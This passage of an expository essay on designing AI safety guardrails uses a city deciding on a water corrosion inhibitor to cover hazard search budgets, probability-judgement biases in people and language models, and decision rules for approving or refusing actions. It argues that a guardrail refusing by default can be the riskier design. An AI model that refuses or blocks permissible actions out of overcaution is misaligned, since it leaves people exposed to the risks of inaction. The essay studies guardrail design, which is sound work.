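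Claims about which technique finds more hazards need care, because they often rest on practitioners' own experience. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, concluded after almost eight years of use that premortems identify risks far more efficiently than other techniques, with up to 60 risks from about half a day of a team's time. That is a good rate, but to show which method finds more risks, we would also need to know what other methods would have found on the same projects. A fair comparison would give separate teams the same design and the same number of hours, then count the distinct hazards that an independent panel accepted.

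### Dividing a budget

Nobody seems to have measured the best way to split draws in hypothesis search, so any starting split is a judgement. For 1,000 draws, a reasonable one would be 400 harm-weighted, 400 from the posterior, and 200 held in reserve until the first results are in. The city also needs a budget for expert review, because discovering B leads to a correction only if experts review it.

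The first 800 draws almost certainly find h3 and h4. If the city then removes both from the harm-weighted target and uses the reserved draws on what remains, its total chance of finding A is 73% and its chance of finding B is 90%. The equal split without revision gave 26% and 92%. Holding back a fifth of the draws therefore nearly triples the chance of finding A and lowers the chance of finding B by only two percentage points.

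In a real search, the city won't know which hypotheses are missing, so it has to judge each method by what it has returned. It should group the results by mechanism before counting them. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), a study of tests for trained agents, groups failures by how the agent behaved and also measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. To stop one group from dominating, *ProbeLLM* (2026) suggests a score that gives limited credit for repetition:

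score = Σ min(n_k, m)

where n_k is the number of failures of type k and m is a cap. With a cap of 5, the first five versions of the lead hypothesis count and the next seven hundred add nothing.

The city can then estimate what more draws would find, using a rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. The chance that the next draw is of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of draws, so 11 such types in 100 draws imply a chance of about 11%. Suppose the latest 100 targeted (harm-weighted) draws contain 2 types seen once and the latest 100 broad (posterior) draws contain 11. If experts usually confirm half of the new types from targeted search as real dangers, but only one in forty from broad exploration, another 100 draws would find about one danger by targeting and about 0.3 by exploring. The next batch should therefore be mostly targeted.

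The share for broad exploration should not fall to zero on this evidence, because reviewers' blind spots affect the confirmation rate. If no reviewer knows about bacteria, they will count B as another harmless hypothesis, and broad exploration will look less useful than it is. Keeping at least a fifth of each batch for broad exploration would give some protection against this. The same minimum makes sense for targeted search, since a few batches without a new danger may mean only that the next one is rare.

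Reviewers should divide their time between high-scoring hypotheses, to catch false alarms, and a random sample of posterior draws, to catch dangers the scorer missed. If they correctly assess 299 random draws and find no misrated danger, the city can be 95% confident that such dangers make up less than 1% of the sampler's output. With 50 draws, the limit rises to about 6%. Most of the 299 draws will be repeats of h1, which reviewers need to assess only once. The sample has to come from the posterior sampler without favoring novel hypotheses.

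When a reviewer finds something like B, the city should pause the search, correct the scorer, and rescore all the stored hypotheses, because earlier draws may include others about bacteria. It should then give most of the next batch to targeted search, which can now look for a kind of danger that the scorer previously rated as harmless.

A few unproductive batches are a poor reason to stop searching. In the Apollo experiment, MOSAT found its first collision after 7 steps and the two-stage method after 12, but the two-stage method was still finding new types after MOSAT had levelled off. In one run, the two-stage method found three new types in quick succession around step 1,200. The city should at least change the starting points before it stops, for example by asking for hypotheses about a different season or a different part of the network. When the Apollo testers moved from one straight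 road to a full city map, they found four types of collision that had never appeared on the straight road.

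## Deciding on the result without refusing everything

Suppose the weights in the city's search are right, the harm scorer is accurate, and the average harm probability is 1.57%. The council then reads a report with a page on lead, a page on the summer toxin and one line on the two reassuring hypotheses, which hold 98% of the posterior. Decades of experiments suggest that its members will think a poisoning is more likely than 1.57%. The distortion can also start earlier, if chemists spend a week thinking of ways the city could be poisoned and are then asked how plausible each one is.

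### What imagining a disaster does to its judged probability

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he had a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. Another 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently won a championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the outcome, and this added nothing to the effect of imagining it.

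Carroll thought that people judge an event likely when it comes to mind easily. Derek Koehler's review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), proposes instead that people explain a possibility by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it accounts for the evidence. While they do this, the review argues, they read the evidence in its favour and look less hard for alternatives. If that is right, a harm search that relies on people is very prone to this bias, because its basic instruction is to assume that the inhibitor poisons residents and work out how.

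Listing possibilities separately has a similar effect. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If s(H) is the support that a person feels for a description H, and A is the alternative, then

judged probability of H = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Breaking the hypothesis H into named parts usually increases its total support. Suppose a councillor gives 2 units of support to "the inhibitor is harmful" and 98 to "it is safe", so the judged probability of harm is 2%. If the report lists five routes to harm and the councillor gives each 1 unit, that probability rises to 5/103, or 4.9%, without any new evidence. If the report also breaks "safe" into parts and the support for "safe" grows in the same proportion, to 245, the probability returns to 2%.

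In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on doctors. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors judged the probability of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half saw a list that also named three of the diagnoses covered by "none of the above", and gave those three plus the new "none of the above" a total of 69%. In Tel Aviv, 52 experts read about a heart attack patient, and each judged the probability of only one of four outcomes, ranging from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The averages for the four outcomes added up to 164%. When there were only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the judgements of 149 medical students added up to 99%, as the theory predicts.

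The study also asked another 148 students to decide whether to recommend a brain scan for a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. 20% recommended the scan when the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32% did when it also named four more serious conditions. This doesn't show which group was right, since the longer list may have reminded students of real dangers. In the heart attack case, though, every group's average estimate was higher than the frequency in the medical literature.

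Idson, Krantz and colleagues report in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that judgements of two complementary outcomes can add up to more than 100% or to less, which the original support theory doesn't allow. The city should therefore expect a detailed list of dangers to raise people's estimates, but shouldn't rely on the effect being any particular size. None of these experiments gave people a calculated probability to start from, and a printed 1.57% may well hold estimates down.

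### What a list of dangers hides

A long list of dangers also makes people forget the ones that are not on it. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed students a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how many of every 100 delayed trips had each cause. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and one for all other problems. Other students answered the same question using a diagram with three of the named branches missing.

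The share for "other" should have risen to cover whatever was missing. *Facts vs. Fears*, by the same researchers (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), reports that in one of the shortened versions this share should have gone from 7.8% to 46.8% but only doubled. Students moved most of the difference to the branches they could see. A second study found the same effect, and its participants also judged starting failures less likely overall when they saw a shortened tree. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly as students. A later replication, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully. The 1978 study also found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important.

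For the city, then, a report on lead and the summer toxin could make both look too likely and the missing hypotheses too unlikely. These two errors don't reliably cancel, so the report should list its estimate of what the search missed as a separate entry.

Some precautions take little time, though none has been tested directly in hypothesis search. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities described in similar detail, so the report should describe h1 and h2 as fully as h3 and h4. *Support Theory* found smaller distortions when people judged frequencies, which is a reason to ask "in how many of 1,000 such cities?" Someone other than the chemists who imagine a danger should estimate its probability.

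### Language models as judges

A guardrail will often use a language model to judge plausibility and harm. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' probabilities often broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. Later tests suggest that the direction of the error depends on the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked two models, in separate questions, whether each of three labels applied, when only one could. The probabilities from a model called Jev added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items, while those from Qwen3.8-27B added up to only 0.71. Listing dangers one by one would probably inflate their total if Jev were the judge, but the same list would make the inhibitor look safer than it is if Qwen were.

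*Latent Coherence* (2026) is the most relevant test for a guardrail because it checks the rule used to calculate the average harm probability. In separate calls, it asks a model for the probability of an event, the probability of each possible hidden state, and the probability of the event in each state. For the city's five hypotheses, that would take eleven calls. The direct answer should match the average calculated from the other ten, and the paper measures the gap in log-odds. Rescaling the states' probabilities to add up to 1 removed at most about a quarter of any model's average gap, so most of the inconsistency has other causes.

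Training can reduce or increase such errors. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) regrouped the answer options in questions for vision models and measured how inconsistent the models' probabilities became. For one small model's most confident answers, the inconsistency score was 9.3 before fine-tuning, 13.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 3.4 after fine-tuning on regrouped questions. Asking for several estimates is a simpler remedy, but *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) found that it doesn't always work.

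These papers test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. They don't measure whether its estimate rises after it imagines a catastrophe, so it remains an open question whether models show Carroll's effect. The city could test its own judge for this in an afternoon by asking for the probability of h3 in a fresh session and again after the judge has written a page about lead poisoning.

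### Three rules for the same inhibitor

Even a perfect estimate of the inhibitor's risk, 1.57%, isn't enough to decide whether to use it, because refusing it has risks too. Suppose the old pipes will go on corroding without it. Under most hypotheses about the corrosion, the chance of a mass poisoning within five years is 0.2%. Under one hypothesis, with a posterior of 2%, corroded joints let sewage into the mains, and the chance of a mass poisoning is 50%. The average risk of refusing is then 0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 1.2%. The inhibitor would stop the corrosion, so the sewage risk doesn't add to its 1.57%.

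Here is how three rules treat the two options. The worst-case rule uses the plausible set from the Bayesian-oracle paper by Bengio and colleagues, with the cut-off α set to 0.01.

| Rule | Adding the inhibitor | Refusing it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm at most 1% | 1.57% | 1.2% | Both fail |
| Worst plausible hypothesis at most 1% | 60% | 50% | Both fail |
| Excess log-odds of harm below 0.5 | 0.27 | 0 | Add the inhibitor |

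A guardrail that applies either of the first two rules only to the proposed action will refuse the inhibitor, leaving the city with a risk that the same rule would have forbidden. The worst-case rule also barely distinguishes the options, since almost any serious decision goes badly wrong under some plausible hypothesis. If the set of plausible hypotheses is wide enough, the rule refuses nearly everything, as it did in the exploding-bandit experiment.

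The third rule is the one in LawZero's 2026 safety case, where Bengio and colleagues define it for a system that decides whether to release an answer. In the city's terms it is

excess = logit P(harm | add the inhibitor) − logit P(harm | refuse)

where logit means the log-odds. The guardrail withholds the answer if the excess reaches a threshold. The designers have to choose that threshold, and should choose it conservatively to allow for errors in the estimates. For the inhibitor, the log-odds are −4.14 with it and −4.41 without it, so the excess is about 0.27. Adding the inhibitor multiplies the odds of a poisoning by about 1.3. A threshold of 0.5 allows this and a threshold of 0.2 doesn't.

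Both terms are probabilities under an intervention, meaning they describe what follows when someone sets the action. Cities with bad pipes are more likely to buy inhibitors, so simply comparing poisonings in cities that use one with poisonings in cities that don't would attribute harm to the inhibitor that the pipes caused.

A threshold on log-odds can allow a large increase in risk and reject a tiny one, which may surprise the council. Raising the risk from 30% to 40% is an excess of 0.44, which a threshold of 0.5 allows, although it means ten more disasters in every hundred such decisions. Raising it from one in a billion to two in a billion is an excess of 0.69, which the same threshold rejects. LawZero's rule partly avoids rejecting such tiny increases by treating every probability below a small floor as equal to the floor. For a harm of fixed size, the ordinary difference in probability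 is the better guide, because the expected number of extra victims is proportional to it. The council should see both this difference, which is 0.37 percentage points here, and the log-odds excess.

Small excesses can also accumulate. Ten decisions that each add 0.27 to the log-odds of the same harm would raise a 1.2% risk to about 15%, even though each decision passed the test. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the total excess across the whole sequence of guarded decisions, measured against a system that never answers.

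### Searching for the harms of refusing

The excess is only as reliable as the weaker of the two searches used to calculate it. Suppose the city searches hard for ways the inhibitor could poison people but only asks its engineers what happens if nothing changes. They describe ordinary corrosion and don't think of sewage, so the estimated risk of refusing is 0.2%. The excess is then 2.07, and the guardrail refuses the inhibitor. If the city had searched equally hard for the risks of refusing, the excess would have been 0.27.

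The error can also go the other way. If the city knew about the sewage but its sampler missed h3 and h4, the estimated risk would be 0.18% for the inhibitor and 1.2% for refusing. The excess would be −1.9, so the inhibitor would appear to make residents much safer.

Bengio and colleagues' rule assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative option. They say that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail controlling an agent needs a conservative default action to fall back on. Assuming that abstaining is safe is reasonable for a chatbot that declines to give a recipe, but not for a water company that has to supply water the next morning.

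The city can draw hypotheses from an equal mixture of three samplers: the posterior, the posterior weighted by the harm of acting, and the posterior weighted by the harm of refusing. No importance weight can exceed 3 in such a mixture. The city should score each hypothesis under both options, so that a hypothesis that raises both risks, such as sabotage at the waterworks, affects both sides of the comparison. Two separate searches might find such a hypothesis for only one option.

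The city also has to define the harm event without naming a cause. It could use "the tap water poisons many residents", which can happen whether the city accepts or refuses the inhibitor. If it used "the inhibitor poisons many residents", a search for the harms of refusing would find nothing, because refusing the inhibitor rules out that event by definition.

If the city refuses the inhibitor, it still has several options. If it could replace its worst pipes and bring the risk down to 0.3%, the excess of the inhibitor over that plan would be 1.67, not 0.27. Someone who wants the inhibitor approved can make it look good by comparing it with the most dangerous alternative, so the council should ask what else the city could do.

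### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

If harm is a yes-or-no event, the poisoning plot h5 adds at most its own posterior, 0.01%, to the average. That limit disappears if the city counts victims instead. With the earlier figures of 2,000 victims under h3, 5,000 under h4 and 100,000 under h5, the expected numbers of victims are 24, 9.5 and 10. If someone then adds a hypothesis in which the compound gradually sterilises humanity and prevents 10^16 future lives, its expected toll is 10,000 even with a posterior of 10^(−12), over 200 times the other three combined.

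The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this problem in a short 2009 dialogue, "Pascal's Mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him, but can't rule out that the mugger will keep his promise. The mugger raises the promised reward until giving up the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it, and Pascal hands it over because he maximises expected value.

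A prior that favours short hypotheses doesn't protect the city from the mugger. Writing 10^99 takes no more characters than writing 10^16, so the stakes can grow by a factor of 10^83 while the prior hardly changes. The city also can't count on an opposite story, in which refusing the inhibitor dooms humanity, to cancel the first. The two would have to be almost exactly equally probable, because even a slight difference, multiplied by 10^16, would decide the matter.

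The usual defence is to ignore hypotheses below some level of plausibility, on the grounds that nobody can estimate such low probabilities. When Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and how sure they were, answers given at odds of 10,000 to 1 were right 87% of the time, and answers given at a million to one or more were right 90% of the time. A calculated posterior should be more reliable than people's confidence in their answers, but the chance of a mistake in the calculation is surely larger than 10^(−12).

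The objection is that any cut-off is arbitrary. A cut-off might count a hypothesis at 0.101% in full and ignore one at 0.099%. It could also ignore a thousand hypotheses at 0.005% each, even though their combined posterior is 5%.

When harm is a yes-or-no event, the city has a fairly good way to choose which hypotheses to discard. Discarding hypotheses, like missing them in a search, changes the average probability of harm by at most their combined posterior. The city can therefore discard the least probable hypotheses it has found, as long as their combined posterior is too small to affect the decision. If the average is 1.57% and the threshold is 1%, discarding hypotheses with a combined posterior of 0.05% doesn't change the decision. The cut-off depends on how far the average is from the threshold. Because it applies to the combined posterior, splitting a hypothesis into variants doesn't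 change what can be discarded. The cut-off must also account for the whole series of decisions. If a guardrail overlooked a real risk of 0.05% in each of 1,000 approvals, the chance of at least one disaster would be 39%.

When severity has no upper limit, nothing similar is available, because a discarded hypothesis can matter however improbable it is. It seems better to define the extreme outcome as a second harm event with a much lower threshold than to cap the number of victims the city counts, since a cap is as arbitrary as a cut-off. For example, the council might refuse anything with more than a one-in-a-billion chance of sterilising humanity. The council still has to choose that number, but the mugger can't change it by claiming more victims, and the council can debate it openly and apply it to refusing as well as to acting.

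### Deferring to a mentor

A guardrail that can only approve or refuse must do one or the other even when an action's safety is uncertain. In their 2020 learning theory conference paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter gave an idealised agent a third option. At any step, the agent can hand the decision to a mentor, which may be a person or an existing policy that people already trust.

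The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined posterior exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 99.9%. It then picks the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst of these models. A higher threshold makes the agent more pessimistic. On its own, such an agent would avoid anything unfamiliar, so it needs to watch the mentor act to learn that some of its pessimistic models are wrong.

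The main theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as a release of lead into the mains. For any such event, one of the agent's models matches the true model until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever after. Because the event has never occurred, this model has fitted all the data as well as the true one, so the data can't have lowered its probability relative to the true model's. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the set of models it considers will include this one, and any plan that would cause the event will look as bad as possible. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes the event by its own action. A second theorem shows that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero.

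The designers don't need to list the events they fear, which is a large advantage over a guardrail with a fixed harm event. But the guarantee assumes that the agent's class contains the true model and the altered copies used in the proof. It doesn't restrain the mentor, and once the mentor has caused an event, that event is no longer unprecedented. It also applies to unprecedented good events much as it does to disasters. Finally, the guarantee is for an ideal agent, which doesn't need to search because it considers every model in its class. A real agent would first have to find the altered copy that would deter it, and its sampler could miss that copy as easily as it missed h3.

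The third verdict is the useful one for the city because it lets the guardrail pass the case to the water engineers when the excess is close to the threshold or the two searches were unequal. The engineers might try the inhibitor on one street in August, with bottled water for the residents, and the result would be a precedent. But deferring carries its own risk if the status quo is dangerous. A risk of 1.2% over five years is about 0.02% a month, so a three-month delay adds roughly 0.06 percentage points of risk.

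### What the reviewer should receive

The entry for each serious hypothesis should let an engineer who takes over the case check the reasoning and change the result. She can do little with "refused: risk 1.57%" alone. The entry for h3 might look like this, with an invented search record.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The inhibitor dissolves the scale inside old lead pipes, and lead enters the water |
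| Plausibility | Posterior 2%, or 1 to 45 against the stable inhibitor; the winter trial is no evidence either way |
| Harm | 60% if true, from a toxicologist who had not seen the first score |
| Search effort | 1,000 draws for harms of adding the inhibitor and 1,000 for harms of refusing; 57 of 60 planted hypotheses found |
| Evidence that would rule it out | Old lead pipe soaked in treated water for three months, with no rise in lead |

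The entry should list plausibility and harm on separate lines because judging them takes different expertise and the two estimates can be wrong in different ways. A chemist can challenge the 2% and a toxicologist the 60%, but neither can easily assess the product of the two. Where a language model supplied a number, the entry should include the exact question it was asked, since the wording and grouping of options can change the answer. The harm figure should be the independent second score, not the score the search used to select the hypothesis.

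The engineer can use the search effort to judge how much it means that a hypothesis is absent from the report. The report should also include a line on each of the three planted hypotheses that the search missed. If all three involved bacteria, she would know where to look next, which she couldn't learn from the figure of 57 out of 60.

The last line is the most useful because it can replace a refusal with a test. Suppose that lead would rise in the soaking test with probability 95% if h3 is true and 2% if it isn't. If lead doesn't rise, the posterior of h3 falls from 2% to 0.1%, and the average harm probability of adding the inhibitor falls to 0.44%, well below the 1.2% for refusing. If lead does rise, the average rises to about 30%. Either result would settle the case, and waiting for it would add about 0.06 percentage points of risk.

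For h5, the equivalent test might be to analyse a few sealed drums from the factory. A hypothesis is harder to deal with if nobody can name evidence that would test it. It may be a story built to survive every test, or a real danger that nobody yet knows how to measure. The engineer should therefore ask how the city would notice the first signs of the danger, and whether it could stop adding the inhibitor in time.
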